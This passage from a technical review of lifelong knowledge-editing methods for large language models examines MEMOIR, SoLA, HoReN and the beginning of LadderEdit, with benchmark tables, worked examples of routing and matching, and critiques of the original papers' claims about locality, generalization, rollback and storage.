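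A mask fixed for each exact input preserves the edits but misses rephrasings, much as GRACE does. The permutation moves most of the training from the columns with the largest activations, where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output, to columns with weaker activations. Edits that share a column therefore disturb each other less. The permutation can't reduce the number of columns that two edits share, because it moves both masks in the same way.

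### Matching by overlap

MEMOIR stores the mask of every edit. For a new input, it computes a mask in the same way and finds the stored mask $m_i$ that shares the most active positions with it. If the shared fraction is at least 0.4, MEMOIR uses the side memory with $m_i$ instead of the input's own mask. Otherwise, it switches the side memory off and uses only the original model.

Suppose each mask selects three of ten columns. An edit trained columns 2, 5 and 9, and a rephrasing selects 2, 5 and 7. The two masks share two of their three columns, which is above the threshold, so the rephrasing uses columns 2, 5 and 9. With its own mask, it would miss the part of the correction in column 9 and pick up another edit's changes in column 7.

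When the researchers removed the matching step and gave each input its own mask, reliability stayed at 0.94, but generalization fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and locality fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

The threshold leaves a reasonable margin above chance. Two random masks of 4,096 columns out of 14,336 share about 29% of their positions. LLaMA2-7B has 11,008 columns, which raises the expected overlap to 37%, and MEMOIR uses a threshold of 0.46 for that model.

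Routing in MEMOIR doesn't drift as edits accumulate, because the masks, like MELO's keys, come from frozen layers below the trained part. Withdrawing one edit is also easier than in WISE. If an operator deletes the edit's mask, questions about that edit go to the original model unless another stored mask is similar enough to match.

MEMOIR's edits still share most of their weights. Each one trains 16.8 million of the 58.7 million parameters in $W_m$, so over 1,000 edits an average column is trained by 286 of them. MEMOIR's advantage over WISE is that a question passes only through the columns of its own edit, rather than through the whole merged matrix. If masks were random, another edit could affect the question through about 29% of those columns. Similar questions share more columns, so a correction is most exposed to later edits about related facts.

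### Up to 15,000 edits

The main experiment in *MEMOIR* makes 1,000 zsRE edits each to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, again one at a time. MEMOIR and WISE both edit layer 27, and both train with random openings before the question. On Mistral, MEMOIR reached a reliability of 0.94 and a generalization of 0.89, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for WISE. The EPFL team then extended the stream on LLaMA-3:

| Edits to LLaMA-3-8B | MEMOIR: reliability | MEMOIR: generalization | MEMOIR: locality | WISE: reliability | WISE: generalization | WISE: locality |
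|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 7,000 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The gap on LLaMA-3 probably makes WISE look weaker than it is. To save time, the EPFL team trained WISE for 30 steps per edit instead of the 70 it uses on other models. WISE scored 0.92 after a single edit and 0.62 after 100, which is lower than after 1,000. Too little training could explain these low early scores. However, MEMOIR also had 30 steps, and the decline of WISE from 0.66 to 0.43 came as the number of edits grew.

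Both methods had a matrix of the same size, so WISE's losses do not mean that 58.7 million parameters are too few for 15,000 short answers. That size allows about 3,900 parameters per edit, slightly fewer than in one GRACE value. How a method reads the shared matrix when answering a question evidently matters a great deal. The comparison with GRACE also weakens the case for WISE's main selling point, its fixed size. Leaving out keys, a codebook with one value of 4,096 numbers per edit reaches 58.7 million parameters only after about 14,300 edits, and by 15,000 edits WISE's reliability is down to 0.43.

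The corrected biographies show a similar difference. After 600 edits, MEMOIR had a perplexity of 1.25 on LLaMA-3 and 1.22 on Mistral, compared with 3.20 and 5.21 for WISE. The two methods are much closer with few edits. In a test with 75 edits about recent topics on GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, reliability was 0.99 for MEMOIR and 0.96 for WISE.

A harder test uses RippleEdits, a dataset whose questions cover the consequences of an edit and other facts about the same subject. One edit places the Academy Award for Best Picture in the Wassoulou Empire, a former West African state. The model should then say that the award is in Africa, but its answers about prizes the award has won should stay the same. After 100 such edits to LLaMA-3, MEMOIR answered 20% of the questions about consequences correctly, WISE 10% and GRACE 1%. On the other facts, MEMOIR scored 0.59 and WISE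 0.06. *MEMOIR* gives no score for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall editing caused. But the near-perfect locality on zsRE clearly doesn't carry over to questions about an edited subject.

MEMOIR is also not strictly fixed in size, because it keeps a mask for every edit. At one bit per column, a mask for LLaMA-3 takes 1,792 bytes, so 15,000 edits take 27 megabytes. That is less than a quarter of the 117 megabytes the side memory needs at two bytes per parameter. The EPFL team expects the single matrix to become the tighter limit on very long streams. They propose spreading edits over several layers but have not yet tested this.

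## SoLA: one frozen adapter per edit, and the evidence on drifting clusters

SoLA (Semantic routing-based LoRA) returns to MELO's separate adapters but drops the clusters. Luo and colleagues published it in March 2026 and motivate it with an experiment on MELO. They ran MELO on the SCOTUS court documents with several different cluster radii. The radius affects how often edits join existing clusters and so move their centres. In each run, they counted the inputs for which MELO retrieved a different adapter from the one it had assigned during editing. Runs with more centre updates had more of these mismatches and lower accuracy on both edited and unrelated documents.

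### How a moving centre loses an edit

The one-dimensional example used for MELO shows how this can happen. It ended with an A cluster centred at 0.75 (keys at 0 and 1.5) and a B cluster centred at 2.4. Both clusters had a radius of 0.825, and all three edits still worked.

Now a fourth edit arrives at −0.9, again with answer A. It is 1.65 from the A centre, which is within $0.825 + 1$, so it joins the cluster and the centre moves:

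$$\frac{0 + 1.5 - 0.9}{3} = 0.2$$

The border between the clusters moves with it, from 1.575 to 1.3, which puts the second edit on the wrong side. When someone repeats that edit's question, the B centre is nearer (0.9 away, against 1.3 for the other centre). But the question lies just outside B's radius, so the original model answers and makes its old mistake again.

A fifth edit, with answer B at 2.0, makes things worse by moving the B centre to 2.2, which is 0.7 from the second question. Unless B's radius has shrunk, MELO now answers that question with an adapter trained on answer B.

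Neither step caused a conflict, deleted a key or changed an adapter. The key at 1.5 is still in the database, at the same position as the repeated question, but MELO misses it because it searches the cluster centres first.

Luo and colleagues also attribute part of the lost accuracy to repeated training of the adapters. That explanation doesn't fit MELO, which trains a separate block for each batch and doesn't update it afterward.

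### What else changes with the radius

The experiment varies the radius, which affects more than the number of centre updates. Yu and colleagues had already found that a larger radius causes more conflicts in MELO, and that conflicts delete edits. A question whose key has been deleted can retrieve another edit's adapter, which would count as a mismatch even if no centre had moved.

A larger radius also covers more unrelated documents. This alone could explain the lower accuracy on unrelated data, since every document inside a cluster goes through an adapter, whether or not the cluster has drifted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MELO loses edits when its clusters are large, but weaker evidence that moving centres are the main cause. A cleaner test would hold the radius constant and compare moving centres with centres fixed at each cluster's first key.

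A method can also avoid drift without giving every edit its own adapter. Four months earlier, *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had described RILKE, which trains small modules that adjust a hidden state. In its compact version, similar edits share a module, but RILKE keeps a frozen key for each edit and looks for the nearest individual key. The clusters only determine which module that key points to, so there is no cluster centre to drift. However, RILKE forms its clusters from a whole collection of edits, so it would need some adaptation for edits that arrive one by one.

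### Frozen adapters and frozen keys

SoLA assigns a new LoRA adapter to each editing task and trains only that adapter, keeping the model and earlier adapters frozen. It stores the hidden state of the input's last token as a key, along with the adapter's number. The adapter and key do not change after training.

When a task contains several examples, each has its own key, and all of these keys point to the same adapter. Elsewhere Luo and colleagues describe every edit as having its own adapter, which is the special case of one example per task.

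For a new input with hidden state $q$, SoLA finds the nearest stored key $k_i$ and applies one fixed threshold:

$$\text{use the adapter of } k_i \text{ if } \text{dist}(q, k_i) < 0.01, \text{ otherwise use the original model}$$

SoLA has no adjustable radii, so a new edit cannot shrink the reach of an old one. The new edit can take over an input only if its key is nearer to that input than the old edit's key.

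SoLA makes this decision once, in the first edited layer, and applies it to the later ones. In BERT the adapters sit in layers 9 to 11, so the decision made in layer 9 applies to all three. Luo and colleagues present this as an advance over methods that need an auxiliary routing network. It differs little from MELO, which also decides once, without a trained router, from a hidden state that its adapters cannot change.

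How far an edit reaches depends on the distance function, which Luo and colleagues don't specify. If it is cosine distance, a threshold of 0.01 admits hidden states within about 8 degrees of the key, which may include close rephrasings. If it is Euclidean distance, as in GRACE, SoLA would recognize little more than exact repeats. The threshold would be tiny compared with the radius of 75 that MELO used for questions to the same T5 model, or the 0.5 that GRACE used.

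SoLA's results don't settle the matter, because they include no separate score for rephrasings. The only evidence is a t-SNE plot in which five questions lie close to their own rephrasings, but the plot doesn't show whether each question is within 0.01 of its rephrasings.

### Results on the three streams

The next table compares SoLA with ELDER and MELO on the streams used for GRACE. Luo and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels for edited and unrelated data in their main table, so the figures below are in the corrected order. Biography scores are perplexities.

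| Method | Questions: unrelated | Questions: edits | Court: unrelated | Court: edits | Biographies: unrelated | Biographies: edits | Biographies: accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| ELDER | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 16.12 | 5.87 | 8.42 |
| MELO | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 17.45 | 1.04 | 2.66 |
| SoLA | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 15.15 | 1.01 | 7.35 |

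SoLA's lead over MELO is small on the questions. On the court documents, it keeps 3 percentage points more of the edits, about 28 of the 931 documents. Drift should matter most in this stream, but SoLA also avoids MELO's deletions and may have more adapters for the same edits, so drift may not explain the whole gain.

The accurate biography sentences are better evidence of precise matching. SoLA leaves their perplexity much closer to the original than MELO does, apparently because far fewer of them activate an adapter made for a neighbouring sentence.

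### Larger models

Luo and colleagues also edited three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using WikiBigEdit and UniEdit, a collection of facts from 25 domains. On the edits themselves, SoLA had a perplexity of 1.00 in five of the six tests and 1.07 in the other. The methods differed little on this measure, because GRACE, ELDER and MELO also scored 1.00 on both datasets with LLaMA-3. GRACE had trouble only with Qwen2, where its perplexity was 2.05 on UniEdit and 16.88 on WikiBigEdit.

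The perplexities on unrelated text differ much more:

| Model and test set | SERAC | GRACE | ELDER | MELO | SoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, UniEdit | 246 | 244 | 173 | 153 | 144 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, WikiBigEdit | 215 | 216 | 178 | 165 | 162 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, UniEdit | 451 | 407 | 241 | 204 | 188 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, WikiBigEdit | 493 | 487 | 304 | 263 | 248 |
| Qwen2-7B, UniEdit | 329 | 316 | 201 | 170 | 156 |
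| Qwen2-7B, WikiBigEdit | 304 | 299 | 225 | 203 | 199 |

Luo and colleagues treat the lowest perplexity as the best result, but an editor should leave perplexity on unrelated text unchanged. The table has no scores for the unedited models, so it is hard to tell which method did this. SERAC and GRACE work very differently, yet their scores are close in most rows, most likely because both sent nearly all of this text to the original model. If so, the unedited perplexity is close to theirs, and SoLA has lowered it by between a quarter and a half. Its adapters would then be acting on a good deal of text unrelated to the edits. The change may be harmless, since the text became more predictable, but it would still be a failure of locality, and a surprising one given the threshold of 0.01.

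### Frozen edits that still fail

The tests of adapter rank, on SCOTUS, contain another puzzle:

| Rank | Edits: when made | Edits: at the end | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Rank 4 works best, and Luo and colleagues use it in all their other experiments. They attribute the drop at rank 10 to overfitting.

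At rank 10, every edit succeeded at first, but 29% of the answers were wrong at the end. If SoLA works as described, the first two columns should be almost identical, because a repeated document is at distance zero from its own key and so retrieves its own adapter, which has not changed since it gave the right answer. Overfitting would not explain the gap, since an overfitted adapter would go wrong on other documents and not on the one it learned.

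One possible explanation is that later edits affect test documents that never needed an edit. The model classified these documents correctly when they first appeared, so they have no key of their own, and a later edit's key may lie close enough to match them. A larger adapter that had overfitted to its own document would then cause more errors. This can't be the full explanation, because false matches should also lower accuracy on the unrelated documents, where it barely changed.

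The choice of layers had a similar effect. With adapters in layers 3 to 5, all edits succeeded at first, but final accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for layers 9 to 11. Luo and colleagues point out that the lower layers mainly capture surface patterns. Freezing prevents later training from damaging an adapter, but these tests show that accuracy on the edited set can still fall substantially.

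### What the 0.08 million parameters are

Luo and colleagues say that SoLA gets its SCOTUS result "with only 0.08M additional parameters". Elsewhere they explain the low figure by the fact that SoLA trains only the current adapter. The dimensions of the adapters support this second reading. In BERT, SoLA adapts one matrix in each of three layers, and each matrix connects vectors of 3,072 and 768 numbers. At rank 4, one adapter therefore has

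$$3 \times 4 \times (3{,}072 + 768) = 46{,}080$$

parameters. This is somewhat less than 0.08 million, for reasons that are unclear, but 0.08 million would not be enough for even two adapters. The figure can only describe what SoLA trains at one time. The keys alone, with 768 numbers each, take up more than that after 105 edits.

The total number of adapter parameters in SoLA depends on how many documents share an adapter, which Luo and colleagues don't report. If each of the 931 documents had its own, the adapters would have 42.9 million parameters, or 39% of BERT's 110 million. If only the roughly 419 documents that the unedited model misclassifies needed one, the total would be 19.3 million. With 50 documents per adapter, as in MELO's released settings, 19 adapters would be enough, with 0.88 million parameters. MELO's blocks for this stream have the same rank and are in the same three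 layers, so each is the same size as a SoLA adapter, and SoLA needs more storage whenever fewer edits share an adapter than share a MELO block. Storage grows linearly with the number of adapters, which Yu and colleagues address in LadderEdit by compressing each adapter after training.

### Removing an edit by deleting its key

An operator undoes an edit in SoLA by deleting its key. If no other key lies within 0.01 of the edited question, the question then goes to the original model, whose weights never changed, and gets the old answer. The operator can keep the adapter in storage and restore the edit later by putting the key back.

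Deleting a key doesn't affect inputs that match a different key, because SoLA compares the input with each key separately. But if someone has corrected two wordings of a question as separate edits, their keys may be close enough for either wording to activate the other's adapter. The operator then has to delete both. Running the question again shows whether any key still matches.

Deletion is also necessary when a fact changes twice, because the new edit cannot work reliably until the old key is removed. The layers below the adapters are frozen, so both corrections of the same question produce identical keys, and nothing in the search favors the newer one.

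Luo and colleagues demonstrate rollback with five zsRE questions. The unedited model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra. The edited model gave the right answer, Cancer, and after they deleted the edit's key, the model answered Hydra again. Three other deletions also restored the original answers word for word. For the fifth question, about the cast of the film *Blow Dry*, they kept the key, and the model still gave the edited answer. The demonstration confirms that the mechanism works, but one retained edit is little evidence about side effects in a memory with many edits. They also did not test rephrasings of the deleted questions.

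Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same idea in *Engram Injection*. They stored two groups of facts in separate removable units attached to a three-billion-parameter model. Adding the units raised recall of one group from 0.01 to 0.98. Removing that group's units returned its recall to 0.01, while recall of the other group stayed at 0.97. Their system weights its units by similarity to the question instead of choosing just one, so the result doesn't transfer directly to SoLA, but it does show that deletion can be precise for many facts at once.

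### Earlier methods that could undo edits

Luo and colleagues claim that SoLA is the first method to make model editing reversible. However, Hartvigsen and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that GRACE's codebook can be detached from the model, so that "edits can easily be undone without impacting the model". They did not test this by deleting edits, but the mechanism is the same in both methods, since removing an edit's key restores the original model's behavior.

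SoLA has an advantage over GRACE when an edit is deleted, because its memory is then the same as if the edit had never been made. In GRACE, several edits can depend on one key, and deleting a key doesn't restore other radii that shrank when it was added. Suppose a key at 0 has a radius of 1, and an edit with a different answer arrives at 1.2. GRACE sets both radii to 0.6. If the operator later deletes the new key, the old one keeps its smaller radius, so a rephrasing at 0.8 that used to get the right correction now gets none.

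*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) is a second precedent. It is designed to keep a language model consistent with a database of facts, and it caches the parameters of every edit. When a fact changes again, OneEdit removes the previous edit before making the new one, and it can withdraw malicious edits in the same way. This works with both GRACE and ROME. For ROME, the cache holds the change to the weights, and a rollback subtracts it. Subtraction is less clean than deleting a key, because ROME computed all later edits with the unwanted change still in place.

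Without such a cache, withdrawing one edit from a model's weights is much harder. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do it without the original model or a full record of the edits. They split the edited matrix into components and trained a gate for each entry in the strongest components, to shrink the entries that carry the unwanted facts. When they tested this on GPT2-XL edited with ROME, 74% of the answers they wanted to keep still agreed with the edited model afterwards.

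## HoReN: comparing directions so that rephrasings find their edit

SoLA's tests don't establish how well it recognizes rephrasings. In May 2026, Fang and colleagues presented HoReN (Hopfield Retrieval with Normalized representations), which they designed mainly for that purpose. It keeps GRACE's codebook and mainly changes how a question is matched to its entry.

### Why GRACE misses rephrasings

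Fang and colleagues measured GRACE's generalization on LLaMA-3.1-8B as 0.06 after 100 zsRE edits, 0.05 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000. Throughout, GRACE kept at least 99% of its edits and left unrelated answers alone. If the codebook were running out of room, generalization would fall as edits were added. It was just as low after 100 edits as after 10,000, so the fault must lie in the matching.

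*WISE* had offered a different explanation two years earlier, that after many conflicts between edits, GRACE's radii are too small to cover a rephrasing. In its tests, raising the initial radius to as much as 500 did not help. But conflicts can't be the whole cause, because GRACE scored only 0.36 on rephrasings after a single edit, when there was nothing to conflict with. The unedited model scored the same on these questions. By 1,000 edits, GRACE's score had dropped to 0.08. A rephrasing that matches no entry should still get the original model's answer, so the drop so far below 0.36 suggests that some rephrasings retrieved another edit's vector.

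Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, attribute the trouble with rephrasings to shared words. "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" often lies closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In such cases, any radius wide enough to cover the rephrasing also covers the question about Portsmouth. This happened in 46% of the CounterFact samples they tested in an early layer of T5-small, compared with 11% in Llama-2-7B. But shared words alone can't explain why GRACE fails on larger models. On zsRE, GRACE got 99% of rephrasings right with T5-small, where the bias was strongest, and none with Llama-2-7B.

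Fang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the length of the vectors. They think the direction of a vector inside a feed-forward block identifies the fact, while its length mostly reflects how the question is worded and how long the question is. Euclidean distance depends on both direction and length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction but are 5 apart, whereas (3, 4) and (4, 3) differ in direction by about 16 degrees but are about 1.4 apart.

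### Keys of unit length

To make a query, HoReN averages the vectors that enter the chosen matrix over the last 60% of the question's tokens and scales the result to length 1. It makes keys the same way. The inner product of a query $q$ and a key $k$ is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. HoReN finds the key with the highest cosine and uses its value if the cosine exceeds a threshold $c$. Otherwise the original model answers.

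As in SoLA, all keys share one threshold, but its value depends on the model. Fang and colleagues use 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which allows angles of up to 32 degrees, and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B, which allows up to 57 degrees.

For vectors of unit length, cosine and Euclidean distance carry the same information:

$$\lVert q - k \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - q \cdot k)$$

A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of 0.55, and the nearest key is the same by either measure. This part of HoReN therefore amounts to GRACE with rescaled vectors and a fixed radius.

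The share of tokens in the average also matters. With 30% or less, generalization after 1,000 edits was only 0.47 to 0.67, because the last few words contain too little information about the question. With 80% or more, locality dropped to between 0.74 and 0.84. Fang and colleagues think this is because the average then includes opening words that many unrelated questions share.

### One step toward the stored keys

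Rephrasings also differ from the original question in direction, so some still fall outside the threshold. HoReN therefore moves each query slightly toward the keys it resembles before comparing them. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, a kind of memory that recovers a stored pattern from an imperfect copy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) developed a version for continuous vectors in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* and showed that its update is the same computation as attention in a language model.

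Let $q_0$ be the original query and $K$ the matrix whose rows are the stored keys. HoReN computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(\beta\, q_0 K^\top), \qquad q_{\text{new}} = \frac{pK}{\lVert pK \rVert}, \qquad q = \frac{(1-\gamma)\, q_0 + \gamma\, q_{\text{new}}}{\lVert (1-\gamma)\, q_0 + \gamma\, q_{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

The softmax gives more weight to keys closer in direction to the query. With $\beta = 20$, a key with a slightly higher cosine similarity gets a much larger weight. The vector $q_{\text{new}}$ is the weighted average of the keys, scaled back to length 1. The damping factor $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the refined query $q$ is 90% original query and 10% $q_{\text{new}}$.

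In an invented example, the keys $k_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ are at right angles, and the threshold is 0.85.

A rephrasing of the first edit has cosines of 0.83 with $k_1$ and 0.10 with $k_2$, so without the step it would narrowly miss. The softmax gives $k_1$ practically all the weight, and $q_{\text{new}}$ is almost exactly $k_1$. After the step, the cosine with $k_1$ is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.83 + 0.1}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.83}} \approx 0.86$$

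and HoReN retrieves the first edit.

An unrelated question has cosines of 0.10 with $k_1$ and 0 with $k_2$. Its weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the step raises its cosine with $k_1$ to 0.21. That is still far below the threshold, so the original model answers.

The example suggests that the unrelated query is safe because it started so far from both keys. With a damping factor of 0.1, no query can turn by more than 6.4 degrees in one step. Fang and colleagues argue instead that the step barely moves an unrelated query because its weights are spread over many keys. But in the example, the unrelated query turned by about 6 degrees and the rephrasing by only 3, because HoReN scales $q_{\text{new}}$ to full length however widely the weights are spread.

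### Why HoReN stops after one step

Without damping, the unrelated query in the example would move to $q_{\text{new}}$ in one step. Its cosine with $k_1$ would then be 0.99, and HoReN would apply the first edit's correction to it. Damping makes this take eleven steps.

Fang and colleagues prove that repeating the undamped update, $q \leftarrow \text{softmax}(\beta\, qK^\top)K$, never raises a quantity called the energy, and that the query converges to a fixed point. That point is a weighted average of the stored keys, whatever the question. Repeating the update until the query converges would therefore erase the evidence that a question is unrelated to every edit.

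The theorem doesn't show that every query reaches a single edit. According to Ramsauer and colleagues, a query can settle near one pattern, at an average of several similar patterns, or at an average of all of them. An unrelated query that settled at a broad average might still fall below the threshold. The theorem also concerns a different update from the damped one that HoReN uses, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They add a guarantee that at least one of the first $M$ steps changes the query by no more than $2/\sqrt{M}$. For a single step this limit is 2, the largest possible distance between two unit vectors, so the guarantee is uninformative for HoReN.

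The experiment is stronger evidence. On zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, locality was about 0.95 with two damped steps, 0.6 with four, and 0.07 with eight or more. Generalization was highest with one to four steps, so further steps helped little with rephrasings and ruined unrelated answers.

### How much each change contributes

Fang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on LLaMA-3.1-8B. All versions in the table average the same share of tokens, and the scores are for 1,000 zsRE edits.

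| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| GRACE with unit-length vectors | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| HoReN (unit length and one step) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| One step without unit length | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Averaging over tokens has almost no effect on GRACE by itself. This weakens another suggestion in *WISE*, that GRACE fails because it relies on a single token's hidden state. Removing the vectors' length raises generalization by 0.26, so length is part of the problem. Most of the improvement comes with the Hopfield step, which adds another 0.60.

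That improvement is surprisingly large for such a small movement. Since the step can turn a query by at most 6.4 degrees, a query must start with a cosine of at least 0.79 to reach the threshold of 0.85. When a single key gets nearly all the weight, as in the example, the query must start at about 0.82 or higher, so the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.82. If the two versions differed only in the step, most of the rephrasings it gained must have started in the narrow band between 0.79 and 0.85.

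That is possible, but another difference may have contributed. With unit-length vectors alone, generalization fell from 0.41 after 100 edits to 0.33 after 1,000, which could happen if this version still shrank radii after conflicts. HoReN's generalization rose from 0.88 to 0.93 over the same range. The ablation has no version with unit-length vectors, a fixed threshold of about 0.8 and no step, so it doesn't show how much the step itself adds.

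In the last row, HoReN takes the step with vectors of their original length, and unrelated answers change almost completely. Fang and colleagues explain that long vectors pull unrelated queries toward stored keys. A fixed threshold on raw inner products also loses its meaning, because a long vector can have a large inner product with a key that points in a rather different direction.

### Storing edits and contradicting them

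HoReN uses the refined query only for searching and always stores the original $q_0$ as the key. If it stored refined queries, each new key would sit closer to the existing ones than the model had placed it. With each edit the keys would crowd closer together, leaving smaller angles to tell edits apart. Storing the original query keeps the keys independent of earlier edits, as in MELO and SoLA.

Each new edit goes through the same search as an ordinary question, with three possible outcomes:

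- **No key exceeds the threshold:** HoReN adds an entry and trains its value for up to 50 steps.
- **The matching entry has the same answer:** HoReN adds no key but trains the existing value further on the new question.
- **The matching entry has a different answer:** HoReN adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged.

Training an existing value further could damage the correction it already provides. This is unlikely to have mattered on zsRE, because the number of stored parameters implies that almost every edit had its own entry.

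Keeping both entries after a conflict works well when the questions are similar but concern different facts. Each question is closest to its own key, and both keys keep their full reach, unlike in GRACE. When someone corrects the same question twice, HoReN ends up with two identical keys, as SoLA does, and the Hopfield step can't separate them because it gives them equal weights. Software usually resolves a tie by taking the first entry in the list, which here would be the outdated answer. Fang and colleagues leave conflicts over time to future work. For now, the operator should delete the old entry before adding the new one.

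### Up to 50,000 edits

For the longest test, Fang and colleagues drew 50,000 edits from a pool of 75,658 zsRE-style questions and applied them to LLaMA-3.1-8B in one uninterrupted stream. HoReN's reliability stayed above 0.99 and its generalization above 0.91 to the end. Locality fell slowly, to 0.89. The competing methods had all shown serious weaknesses by 10,000 edits:

| Method | 1,000 edits: reliability | 1,000: generalization | 1,000: locality | 10,000 edits: reliability | 10,000: generalization | 10,000: locality |
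|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

GRACE, WISE and HoReN all edit layer 29 in this test. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that GRACE works poorly at late layers, at least in T5, so it might do better at another layer. But HoReN's results show that layer 29 contains enough information to recognize rephrasings.

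AlphaEdit failed suddenly, with locality dropping from 0.65 after 2,000 edits to 0.03 after 5,000. UltraEdit declined much more gradually. *UltraEdit* reports high accuracy for up to 2 million edits, and the table doesn't contradict this for the edits themselves, but it does show damage to unrelated answers.

HoReN's own loss of locality probably comes from crowding among its keys. Fang and colleagues say that adding entries doesn't move existing decision boundaries, but every new key matches the questions within its threshold. It also takes some of the softmax weight, which changes where the step moves other queries. With 50,000 keys, an unrelated question is more likely to lie close to one of them. A locality of 0.89 means about one in nine answer tokens differed from the original model's. The loss could be larger in ordinary use, because zsRE's unrelated questions are easy to tell apart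 from the edits, as Rizwan and colleagues point out.

### Harder questions and a different architecture

WikiBigEdit is a harder test because its locality questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, HoReN scored 0.99 on reliability, 0.75 on generalization and 0.65 on locality, compared with 0.80, 0.62 and 0.19 for AlphaEdit. HoReN still changed about a third of the answer tokens on neighbouring questions.

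HoReN's locality had already dropped to 0.68 after 500 edits and fell only to 0.63 by 3,000. Since it depends so little on the number of edits, the likely cause is again the matching, as with GRACE's missed rephrasings. Fang and colleagues attribute the low locality to WikiBigEdit's more complex prompts, which can mention several entities or dates. Shared words probably contribute too, since two questions on different facts about the same person have many tokens in common, and averaging across 60% of the tokens makes their queries similar.

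Rizwan and colleagues address shared words directly with PENME, which passes each hidden state through a small trained network that brings rephrasings closer together and pushes similar-looking questions apart. For 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, PENME had a generalization of 0.91 and a locality of 0.87, while GRACE scored 0.00 and 1.00. Training the network requires examples of both kinds of question. When they trained it beforehand on other CounterFact samples and froze it, which is closer to lifelong editing, generalization was 0.82 and locality stayed at 0.87. On zsRE the frozen network scored lower, at 0.79 and 0.72. HoReN needs no such training, only a threshold and a share of tokens chosen for each model. The two teams used different hard test sets, so it is unclear which method handles questions about related facts better.

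HoReN also generalizes less well on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, where its generalization score was 0.69 after 2,000 edits and 0.66 after 10,000. On three other models, it scored 0.89 to 0.93 after 10,000 edits. GPT-OSS-20B divides its feed-forward blocks among many experts, so Fang and colleagues attached the codebook to an attention matrix instead. They attribute the lower score to that choice, since their argument about direction concerns the vectors inside feed-forward blocks. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one model. Attaching the codebook to an attention matrix in LLaMA would test it directly.

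Fang and colleagues tested HoReN on UnKE, a dataset whose answers are passages of several sentences, using ROUGE-1, a score for word overlap with the correct text. On the original questions, HoReN's score fell from 0.58 after 10 edits to 0.40 after 500, while the score of an editor designed for this dataset fell from 0.45 to 0.22. HoReN declined less, but training a separate value for each edit doesn't guarantee stable results on long answers. Matching errors may account for some of the decline, and the later passages may also have been harder.

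### Memory still grows with every edit

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that HoReN's memory still grows linearly with the number of edits. Better matching doesn't reduce the growth, because each separate fact still needs its own value.

The values are already small. When Fang and colleagues replaced them with rank-4 LoRA adapters, storage for 1,000 edits, excluding keys, rose from 4.09 to 32.64 million parameters, while zsRE scores changed by at most 0.01. To slow the growth in storage, they suggest storing keys at lower precision, building values from shared components, or merging edits with similar meanings.

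## LadderEdit: compressing each adapter after training

LadderEdit stores a LoRA adapter for each edit, as SoLA does, but shrinks it after training. Yu and colleagues, a different team from MELO's developers, presented the method in October 2026. On LLaMA-3-8B, each adapter has rank 8 and 5.05 million parameters before compression, or about 10 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is over a thousand times the size of a HoReN value, which is a single vector.

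A single fact shouldn't need that much space. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, trained an adapter of about the same size for each of 150 films. The facts about a typical film take up 188 bytes as text.

### The singular value decomposition

LadderEdit shrinks adapters with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple terms in order of strength. An adapter's correction $BA$ has rank 8, so it has eight terms:

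$$BA = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_8 \ge 0$$

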